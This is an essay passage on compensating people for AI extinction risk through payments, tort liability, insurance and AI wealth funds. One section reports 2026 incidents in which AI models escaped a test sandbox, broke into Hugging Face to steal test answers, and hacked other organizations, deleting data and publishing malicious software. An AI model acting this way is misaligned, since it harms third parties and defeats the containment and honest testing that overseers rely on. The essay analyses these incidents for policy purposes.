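But the estimate values the world as an investment that yields 5% a year and, as the commenter admitted, leaves out the value people place on staying alive. Valuing every life at Jones's $10 million would raise the bill to about $3.9 trillion a year. Scaling that value down in proportion to each country's average income would bring the bill to about $600 billion.

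The equal payments are a bigger problem, because the timing matters. If AI killed everyone in 2035, developers would have made only about a sixth of the payments. Theusch would have to live to 132 to receive the last one. To compensate people in advance, developers would have to pay most of the money before the most dangerous years, so the early bills would be much larger than $104 billion.

### Disputed odds

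A developer can't pay for a risk without an estimate of its size. Insurers already hesitate to cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data, according to EconoFact. If each life is valued at $10 million, the yearly risk estimates given earlier would lead to payments ranging from $200 a person (the bottom of LEAP's range under slow progress) to more than $100,000 (Hubinger's figure).

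Soares suggests using prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event reflects how likely people think it is. These would work badly for extinction because no one who bet on it could collect, so the price would stay near zero whatever people believed. A loan could get around this. Suppose a skeptic lends $90 today and the borrower promises to repay $100 later if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, the skeptic breaks even if the risk is 10%. But over twenty years, interest and the fear of default would affect the price far more than a 1% risk of extinction.

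So an official body would have to choose a number that many experts reject. It could start at the bottom of the range of estimates, since overcharging for an imaginary risk would be hard to defend. Even then, at $200 each, Americans alone would get $68 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Only someone who thinks the risk is practically zero, as a few researchers do, could treat the dispute as a reason to charge nothing.

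### One refusal

Soares describes the payment as a trade that leaves both sides better off, but people can refuse a trade. One commenter would accept a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. This fits the earlier model, in which no payment is enough once the risk exceeds about 14%. If developers needed everyone to accept, one rich person could stop them all by refusing.

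At a 1% risk, fewer people would refuse no matter how much they were offered. A truck driver accumulates a 1% risk of dying at work over about 37 years, and accepts it for wages. Some people would still sincerely refuse, and others would pretend to refuse so they could get more money. If 340 million people had to sign, the last one left could demand almost the entire profit.

A court or a legislature could avoid this problem by setting the price and making everyone take it. But if it chose a sum that 95% of Americans would accept, the other 17 million would still bear a risk they had refused. The payment could compensate most people, but it would no longer be a trade, and developers would need permission from somewhere else, such as the elections Häggström wants.

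### Leaving the country, and setting the price

A developer with a large bill in the United States might move to a country that charges nothing. Governments could discourage this by letting a company sell AI in their markets only if it had paid for the risk, wherever it was based. Most developers need American and European customers, so moving would gain them little. Oil shipping has a similar requirement. Tankers have to carry liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and when tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get it, they had nowhere to unload.

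This would not stop a government that builds AI for its army and doesn't sell it. It also might not stop a private developer in time, because a dangerous system could escape during training, before the developer sells anything. Unlike a tanker, which can't spill oil in a port it never enters, an AI built in one country could kill people in every country.

Several commenters worried more that the official who sets the price could abuse that power, much as Warren fears governments would abuse bans. One gave the example of a ban on gay sex because God might punish the city with a hurricane. Courts can reject that ban for lack of evidence, but the evidence about AI supports a wide range of figures. An official could claim that respectable experts supported $200 a year, which would be a heavy tax, or $100,000, which would close the industry.

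The collider is an example of people judging a risk they wanted to run. The group that used the Moon's survival initially said that limits on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". At Jones's price, compensation for a risk that large would be $1,000 per American. The group withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but by Kent's account the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and Kent knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits well before any particular experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. Similarly, a legislature that fixed the method for setting a price before knowing which company would pay would be less able to favor or punish that company.

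### What Theusch would get out of it

Having to pay might make developers more careful, but only if each developer's bill depends on what it does. A flat fee would make AI more expensive without making it safer. Soares wants reckless developers to pay more. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 billion and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99%. At Jones's price, the developer's American bill would fall by $340 billion, so it would adopt the measure. As with Simonson's shot, though, this is a reason to charge developers, but it doesn't justify paying Theusch.

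A payment could also recognize that Theusch had a right not to be endangered. The amount would then matter less than the admission, as with the token dollar for Summers. But Theusch might fairly answer that a developer that respected his right would have asked him before taking the risk.

The third possibility is that money gives him a better life in the years before the danger. With $100,000, he could stop driving earlier or visit places he has only driven through. One person can always do this by buying things other people have made. It works less well if every American gets $100,000 in the same year, because together they would try to buy more than the country produces, and much of the money would go into higher prices. Developers can improve people's lives before the peak only by giving up real resources, such as the builders and electricity that now go into data centers. If the peak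 is 18 months long and close, developers can improve those months only so much, however large the debt.

### Cash or safety

The same money might do Theusch more good if developers spent it on lowering the risk. With $8 billion, they could give everyone on Earth a dollar or fund safety research that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. If we value his life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 to him, so he should prefer the research. Safety research has an advantage because it protects everyone at once, whereas developers have to divide cash eight billion ways.

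The advantage disappears if the research achieves too little. At one in ten million, Theusch would do equally well with the dollar. He would do better with cash under the assumptions of Jones's main case, in which spending a year's American output on safety would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. That reduction would be worth $8.5 trillion to Americans but cost $29 trillion. But Jones was modeling trillions of dollars in spending. The first few billion would presumably go to the most useful precautions, and could do much more good per dollar than the last few trillion.

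Even when the research is worth more on average, some people could reasonably insist on cash. A very poor person might need a dollar today more than a tiny reduction in risk. If she would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $50, that implies a value of $500,000 per life, so the one-in-a-million reduction is worth only 50 cents to her. Developers who chose the research would be spending her dollar on something that mainly benefits richer people.

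Theusch could also say that the developers owed him the research anyway. A taxi driver can't count the cost of working brakes as a payment to his passengers. If a careful developer would have spent the $8 billion regardless, that spending doesn't compensate anyone for the remaining danger.

Theusch would have a further reason to want cash if the developer controlled the research budget. Work that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it easier to sell, and a company might call all of it safety research. An independent fund would reduce that problem. But some risk would probably remain even after the fund had paid for every project whose risk reduction was worth its cost, and another dollar would then do him more good as cash than as research funding.

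## Liability for near misses and insurance for AI developers

Soares would make developers pay before anything goes wrong, so an official would have to set the price from disputed forecasts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make them pay after a small accident, when a court has more evidence. Because no court can award damages after extinction, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of extinction in *near misses*, cases where an AI system did limited harm but could have done far more.

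In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their illness. Weil would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victim's loss, because nobody who released such a system could have been confident that it wouldn't cause worse harm.

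### A $10 billion award

Suppose that releasing the system carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 trillion ÷ 100,000, or $100 million, and Weil wants the developer's expected liability to equal that amount. If there was only a 1% chance of a near miss that somebody could sue over, the award in that case would have to be a hundred times the expected loss, or $10 billion.

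Suppose also that the trial made a hundred patients ill and did $100,000 of harm to each. Weil would divide the punitive damages in proportion to their injuries. Each patient would then get $100,000 for the illness and $100 million in punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

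Here $S$ is one plaintiff's punitive damages and $N$ is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate ($100 million). $C_P$ is the plaintiff's own injury ($100,000). $C_T$ is the ordinary harm the developer should have expected (a 1% chance of $10 million, or $100,000).

The last fraction measures how closely the risk of the injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. $E_P$ is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average for all the injuries the system might cause. The example assumes $E_P$ and $E_A$ are equal.

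Weil mistakenly suggests that courts could estimate $C_T$ from the harm the system actually did. The calculation works only if courts use the harm expected beforehand. In the example, the actual harm is $10 million, and using it would cut the total award to $100 million. The developer had a 1% chance of paying that award, so its expected liability would be $1 million, a hundredth of the risk it imposed.

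Even when calculated correctly, awards for near misses soon become too large for anyone to collect. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. The award in the example is already at that limit, and it assumes a thousand near misses for every catastrophe. With only ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the largest policy would cover 1% of it.

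Extinction would also cost far more than $10 trillion. At Jones's $10 million per life, the loss is $80,000 trillion. A 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction would call for an award of $80 trillion, still assuming a 1% chance of a near miss. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay the full award only if its system's chance of killing everyone had been below 1 in 4 million. Weil accepts that some risks are too high for this method. Forecasts of 1% or more cover all AI systems together, while a court would assess only one. But a 1% risk spread evenly over a thousand systems is still 1 in 100,000 for each.

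The proposal also depends on dangerous systems causing near misses before they cause a catastrophe. A capable system might behave well until it could do much greater harm. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil admits both problems and would consider requiring government approval of new systems, as for drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

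### What would have to change in court

In most injury suits the victim has to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody knows which precautions would have made an AI system safe. Courts also rarely consider whether the developer should have built the system at all, just as they consider whether a driver in a crash was speeding but not whether he needed such a heavy SUV.

Weil proposes *strict liability*, which already requires people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers to pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Judges could extend it to advanced AI without new legislation. Weil considers this a modest step, but one that judges are unlikely to take unprompted.

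A developer could still argue that nobody foresaw the particular way its system failed. Weil wants courts to ask only whether harm of that general type was foreseeable. Developers would find it hard to deny that it was, since they warn about such harm themselves.

Punitive damages would need a much larger change in the law, because American courts award them only for malice or recklessness. Weil argues that their main purpose is to make up for cases in which ordinary damages are too low to deter, and that this purpose has nothing to do with malice. The scholars Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts didn't follow it. Weil doesn't expect courts to accept it now, and looks to legislatures instead.

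A new law would still have to satisfy the Constitution. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensatory damages, and in Weil's example they are a thousand times as large. In 2007 it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and almost all of Weil's award is for endangering such people. Weil thinks a statute might help by giving developers fair warning. It would do that, but it doesn't obviously answer the 2007 objection to punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

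In almost every American state, relatives can sue for their own losses from a death, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost by dying. Read literally, these laws would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that a court would read them that way, but still wants states to amend them.

Juries would also have to choose between experts whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That is reasonable if a developer faces many lawsuits. But in a single $10 billion case, a bad verdict could ruin a careful company or let a reckless one avoid paying.

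Weil concedes that legislatures have usually made suing harder, but hopes that politicians frightened enough to consider banning advanced AI would find liability mild by comparison.

### Who collects

The $10 billion reflects a danger to everybody, but it goes to a hundred patients. Theusch faced the same danger and gets nothing. This isn't a flaw by Weil's standard, because Weil regards deterrence as the main purpose of lawsuits against companies and compensation as a happy byproduct. Weil would also let legislatures divert part of the award to an AI safety fund, which might make Theusch safer but wouldn't pay him.

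The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it escapes everyone's control. Hanson worries less than many people about this, and wanted a rule that would be cheap if the danger is small and useful if it is large. Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They would owe

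$$D = (M+H) \times F^{N}$$

where $H$ is the victims' loss and legislators choose $M$ and $F$. $N$ here is a count of how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control
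- it stole other people's property

Suppose the drug trial showed three of these signs and did $10 million of harm. If $M$ is $1 million, the developer owes $11 billion when $F$ is 10 and $88 million when $F$ is 2. Legislators' choice of $F$ would matter more than almost anything a court found about the accident. Weil objects that many of the signs come in degrees and don't deserve equal weight. Hanson's formula leaves juries less to decide because it doesn't measure the risk.

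In a 2024 note, Hanson added that most of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. If that means the public, it changes what the award is for. Divided among eight billion people, Weil's $10 billion is $1.25 each. That is the right sum, even if it sounds insulting. Before the release, Theusch had a 1% chance of receiving $1.25, which was worth 1.25 cents, the same as his equal share of the $100 million expected loss.

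A shared award would work like McCarthy's guarantee to compensate any injury, except that it would pay out after a near miss, while people are still alive to collect. It is the only version of Weil's idea that compensates everyone for exposure. Mailing someone $1.25 would cost more than the payment is worth, so a government would have to save up several awards before paying them out, or take the money off people's taxes. If the first serious accident killed everyone, nobody would have received anything.

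### Insurance and who covers the rest

Weil proposes that a regulator estimate the worst harm a new system could do and allow its release only if the developer has enough insurance to cover that harm. An executive who dismisses the danger would then have to convince a cautious insurer. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so their laws would have to change.

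The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Today the industry provides the money. Each plant carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any loss above that, but not to pay a particular sum.

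Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a comparable pool for AI. If one developer couldn't pay for a disaster, the others would cover the rest, and riskier companies would contribute more. This would give competitors a reason to watch one another. But the plan's suggested measures of risk include computing power and revenue, which mostly reflect size, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one.

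Weil thinks a liability cap like the one for nuclear accidents makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. Once damages reach the cap, further harm costs the company nothing, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise the money. Suppose a developer's insurer sells $1 billion of bonds that pay high interest. If no AI disaster of a specified kind happens within, say, three years, the investors get their money back. If one does, they lose it and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The money is already set aside, so claimants don't have to seek it from a bankrupt company. But the market for such bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, was worth only somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025.

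| Scheme | Who pays | When | Limit | Who bears the loss above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer and any insurer | After a near miss and a successful lawsuit | What they can afford | Everyone exposed to the risk |
| Hanson's foom liability | The developer and its insurer | After an accident with warning signs | The insurance plus the developer's wealth | Victims and the public |
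| Required insurance | The insurer, funded by premiums | After an injury | About $10 billion at present | The developer until it goes bankrupt, then the victims |
| Price-Anderson | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | After a nuclear accident | About $16 billion | Victims, unless Congress votes for more |
| Pool of AI developers | The developer at fault, then its competitors | After a disaster one company can't pay for | What the pool's rules require | Victims or taxpayers |
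| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for interest | After a disaster that meets the bond's terms | The money investors put in | The developer, then the victims |

For extinction, the only use of these schemes is to make developers more careful beforehand.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a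 misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident.

Some of the organizations had clear losses. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and hired forensic specialists. One Claude model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Neither company's report mentions compensation, though Anthropic was working to repair the damage with the organizations it had reached.

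It is less clear that they could win damages. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune (*When AI goes rogue*) that lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial harm caused by negligence. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability after these break-ins, but concedes that strict liability has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does count the cost of investigating a break-in as a loss, but it requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask how the Act applies when the hacker is an AI agent that no human told to break in.

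Whether these were near misses depends on what would have prevented them. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. But that wouldn't have made the models less reckless, so a court using Weil's formula might find a weak link to catastrophe and award little. OpenAI's case looks closer to a near miss, because its models got past the barrier meant to contain them, and a better barrier would also guard against a worse escape.

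Other evidence also suggests a serious danger at Anthropic. The company first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but changed its view after a longer investigation. When it recreated part of the malicious-package incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Weil wants juries to have this kind of evidence. However, Anthropic also found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide their actions, which makes it seem very unlikely that they were trying to take over the world.

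Hanson's formula would be harsher. The package incident arguably showed four of the eight signs, since the model acted as an agent, could do many kinds of tasks, used stolen credentials and was poorly supervised. With $M$ at $1 million and $F$ at 10, Anthropic would owe $10 billion before the court counted any losses.

A company that expected to pay $10 billion for each accident it found might stop looking for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two organizations it initially managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Legislators could require such reviews, or reduce awards against companies that report their own accidents. A reduction would fit Weil's reasoning, since a company that reports every accident is less likely to escape paying for one.

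### Where the law stands

Strict liability for advanced AI was still mainly a proposal in 2026. Weil presented the full plan at Harvard in February (Harvard College, 2026). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

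Insurers have become less willing to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If many insurers use them, a company that injures someone through generative AI may have no insurance to cover the victim's claim.

An Illinois state senator instead proposed protecting developers from liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, Illinois General Assembly, 2026) covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly,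 and if it had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. A developer could also satisfy the publication rules by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or to testing by a federal agency.

If an AI acting on its own killed 99 people and did little other damage, their families could sue the developer under ordinary law, but because of the threshold, the developer might owe the families nothing if the AI killed 100.

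OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, according to a Wired report quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic backed a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports. On May 22 the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different law, which requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and to undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

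### What a liability limit takes away

A limit on liability takes something of value even from people who are never hurt. Suppose Theusch has a 1-in-10,000 chance of suffering a $1 million injury in an AI disaster that most people survive. If the developer would be required and able to compensate him fully, that guarantee is worth $100 to him today. If a new law caps his compensation at $100,000, the guarantee is worth $10, so he has lost $90 before any disaster occurs.

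The cap costs a potential victim less if the disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway. If the developer could have paid each victim only $150,000, the potential victim's guarantee was worth $15, and the cap costs him $5.

A cap on liability for extinction could weaken lawsuits over near misses far too small for the cap to cover, even though nobody could collect damages after extinction. Weil's awards make a developer pay in advance for the damages it would owe for a catastrophe if anyone could collect them. If a law like SB 3444 set those damages at zero, a developer could argue that there are none to pay in advance.

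People who lived near planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents before any accident had happened. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, when it was still $560 million. The court reasoned that victims got a fair substitute for an uncertain right to sue: a guaranteed fund, no need to prove fault after a major accident, and a promise that Congress would act if the money ran out. It left open whether the Constitution requires any substitute.

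SB 3444 offered much less in return. It would have required developers to publish documents, which might make an accident less likely, but it would not have required insurance or a fund for victims. A fair trade would replace the compensation that the limit removes. In the first example, the government could promise to pay Theusch the other $900,000 if he is injured, with developers covering the cost of that promise. Alternatively, the developer could pay him the $90 now.

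## A share of AI's gains as payment for the risk

Developers can't afford to pay everyone in cash before the danger, but if AI goes well they may become rich enough to pay afterwards. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that everyone exposed to the risk of creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, should share in what it produces. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but "would receive her share of the risk" anyway. Fairness therefore requires that she, like everyone else alive during the dangerous transition, also get "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

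Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change policy for people with many different values, and they mean this argument for anyone who cares about fairness at all. They therefore don't defend a particular theory of fairness, and they don't explain why imposing a risk creates a debt or how large a "commensurate" portion would be. McCarthy's theory could fill both gaps, since it holds that imposing a risk infringes a right and that the debt equals the harm multiplied by its probability.

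### Risk, need and stability

Suppose the danger lasts from 2035 to 2040. A billionaire who lives through it can claim compensation because he bore the same risk as the girl, even though he doesn't need the money. A poor child born in 2041 may need it more than either of them but has no claim. Someone who wanted to relieve poverty or reduce inequality would pay the child and not the billionaire.

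Bostrom and colleagues also give reasons for sharing that don't depend on exposure to risk. Nobody knows yet who will profit from superintelligence, and most people would prefer a secure income to a small chance of a fortune, so they would gain by agreeing now to share. Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. Sharing might also keep wealth and power from shifting so suddenly that institutions break down.

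These reasons lead to different payments. A government that wanted only stability could pay the people most likely to cause trouble and stop paying once they calmed down. If it were compensating people for risk, it would owe quiet people just as much, and the amount would depend on how large the risk had been.

Bostrom and colleagues generalize the argument about risk into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, especially when nobody could fully compensate the actual harm because the victim would be dead or the person responsible couldn't pay. They also warn that charging for risks can discourage useful experiments. Suppose a new AI system carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, an expected loss of $80 billion at Jones's $10 million per life. The system would also give the public $500 billion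 in medical benefits that the developer can't charge for, and earn the developer $20 billion in profit. A developer that had to pay the $80 billion would cancel the system, and the world would lose benefits worth far more than the risk it avoided. If the developer instead owed the public a fifth of its profit, it would still go ahead.

### A promise that pays only survivors

Suppose a developer promises Theusch $100,000 once the dangerous years are over. If there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills him first, and he is otherwise sure to live that long, the promise has an expected value of $90,000, ignoring interest. To make it worth $100,000, the developer would have to promise about $111,000. In general, to match a cash payment of $D$, the developer has to promise $D/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the risk. At a 1% risk, that is only about $101,000.

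The model used earlier to price large risks already assumes that only survivors enjoy the money, so a payment made only if the catastrophe doesn't happen can still compensate people for the risk. Cash in advance is better mainly because people can spend some of it before the danger.

Theusch's age reduces the value of the promise more than the risk of catastrophe does. If the developer pays in 2050, Theusch will be about 82, and he has roughly a 50% chance of living that long even without a catastrophe. That makes the promise worth about $45,000 to him. If he dies of a heart attack in 2035, he gets nothing, although he bore the risk for years. A 20-year-old with the same promise would very probably collect.

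The developer could fix part of this by letting Theusch leave the promise to his children or sell it. Investors might buy it, because it pays if humanity survives. A buyer who expected a 10% risk of catastrophe and wanted 5% interest a year would pay about $28,000 today for $100,000 in 2050. Theusch could spend that money before the danger, and it wouldn't matter to the buyer whether he lived to 82.

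A promise could still be a fair exchange if someone who understood the risk and was free to refuse would accept it. The payment would have to make up for the delay and the chance of never collecting, and someone would have to be able to enforce the promise. The payment would also have to be in addition to whatever Theusch would receive anyway. If everyone in 2050 gets $40,000 a year because the world can easily afford it, that income doesn't compensate him for the risk. Even an extra $100,000 may improve his life much less then than it would today.

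### What the promise costs a developer

The obvious objection is that a promise to share AI's gains costs the developer nothing today, so it gives the developer no reason to be careful. The developer never pays if AI kills everyone, and pays out of an enormous fortune if AI goes well.

A fixed promise slightly weakens a developer's incentive to reduce the risk. Promising $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans creates a possible debt of $34 trillion, owed only if they survive. At a 10% risk of extinction, the developer can expect to pay $30.6 trillion. If it cuts the risk to 1%, it can expect to pay $33.7 trillion. Its owners would presumably still want to reduce the risk because they prefer to live, but the promise gives them no further reason to do so. A promise that shrank with the risk would avoid this problem, though an official would again have to estimate the risk.

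A promise may also be hard to enforce against a company that controls superintelligence. A developer could answer both objections by handing over shares now, while courts can still force it to and its owners would still feel the loss.

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require such a transfer. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares to give the fund half the company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion, which would halve each existing owner's portion. This tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, according to a summary of the act.

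This would cost owners something today, and it would make expansion more expensive, because a company that later sold new shares to investors would have to give the fund an equal number. But it would not reward care. The fund would take half of every company, whether careful or reckless, and after that owners would give up no more shares for a dangerous training run. To reward care, a government would have to link the transfer to the risk, for example by taking 2% of a company's shares for a system with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and 0.2% for one with a 0.01% risk.

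Shares do have one advantage over cash: they usually carry votes. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could put representatives on company boards. The representatives could favor public safety even when that hurt profits, and with half the votes, they could block a dangerous project.

But public ownership could also make a government less willing to restrain AI, because stopping a profitable project would reduce everyone's dividend. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking "insurance against regulation". If so, a company might willingly give up a few percent of its shares and then take more risks. It would be less willing to give up half. The Congressional Research Service also warned that Sanders's transfer could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS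 (2026).

### The funds people have proposed

Several politicians and AI companies want the public to own part of the industry, but the main proposals don't justify this as payment for the risk that people like the girl in Azerbaijan bear.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects ideas that the company doesn't necessarily endorse. One is a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI, intended for a future of "dramatic job losses and worsening inequality". Another is a tax on automation to offset "negative externalities imposed on displaced workers". Bostrom and colleagues also base their claim on a negative externality, meaning a harm that an activity imposes on outsiders, but the harm in their case is a risk of death rather than the loss of a job.

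OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to passages Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". In the proposal, OpenAI also warns about losing control of AI, but under a separate principle, and it proposes safeguards and regulation for that danger instead of payment.

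OpenAI left open how to fill the fund. Gardels reports that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 5% of each company after two years and 22% after ten, which is slow if the worst danger is only a few years away.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also deals with catastrophe and income separately. For catastrophic risk, he proposes compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. He discusses a basic income and investment accounts for everyone as responses to lasting job loss.

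Sanders's bill comes closest to a claim for compensation. According to its findings, a few rich owners took people's creative work "without permission, acknowledgment, or compensation", and AI is a product of humanity's collective knowledge. But this would be compensation for the use of people's work. Someone who had never written or recorded anything would have a weak claim to it, even though they would have a full claim to compensation for exposure to AI risk. The findings mention safe development as a reason to give Americans "a seat at the table", not as a reason to pay them.

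The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% yearly dividend could start at more than $1,000 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that would compensate for a yearly risk of death of about 10 in 100,000. This is within the LEAP panel's range for slow progress, but less than half its lowest figure for rapid progress. The source of the first year's $350 billion is also unclear, because the bill says no payment may require the fund to sell its shares, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends.

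Even if Theusch got the $1,000, it would pay for his share of humanity's knowledge, so the developers could still owe him for the risk. A single payment would settle both debts only if it were large enough to cover them.

Alaska shows that a government can pay its residents a share of economic gains. It has paid them a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982, and set the payment at $1,200 for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022. The state pays it because it earned money from oil, and does not adjust it for any danger residents face.

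National funds would also leave out most of the people at risk. OpenAI's fund is for citizens and Sanders's is for Americans. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, wants one for the United Kingdom in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from any of them. If Sanders's $350 billion a year were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $44 a year. Limiting the fund to Americans also fits poorly with Sanders's own argument, since the knowledge that AI companies used came from all over the world.

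President Trump has also spoken of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A stake that the government keeps wouldn't pay Theusch anything.

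### Who owes the money

Developers are the obvious ones to owe compensation, because they choose to build the systems and could stop. But if they raise their prices to cover it, their customers pay, as airline passengers would in Nozick's airport example. The lowest of the earlier bills, $68 billion a year for Americans, is about 63% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. The two companies could cover it by raising prices by that percentage, if no customers left, and a $20 subscription would then cost about $32.60. Charging customers seems reasonable, since they benefit from AI and help pay for the next model.

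Investors are more clearly responsible than customers, because they put up money in the hope of profiting from the gamble, and Anthropic warned them about it in its prospectus. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, so Theusch couldn't bill them for the rest of his compensation. Transferring shares avoids this problem because it takes part of the investment itself. But if Theusch's retirement fund owns AI shares, he would be paying a little of his own compensation.

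The people who gain most from AI may not be born yet. Someone born in 2060 could inherit a safer and much richer world without having lived through the danger. It seems unfair for them to get these benefits free when others bore the risk.

But later people didn't impose the risk, and they can't refuse the gains they inherit. Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines neighbors who set up a loudspeaker system and take turns spending a day entertaining everyone. He argues that even if you have sometimes enjoyed listening, you don't have to take your turn if you never agreed to take part, because people can't hand out benefits and then demand payment. Someone born in 2060 has an even stronger case for refusing to pay, since the listener could have avoided the benefit by closing the window.

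### Borrowing from later people

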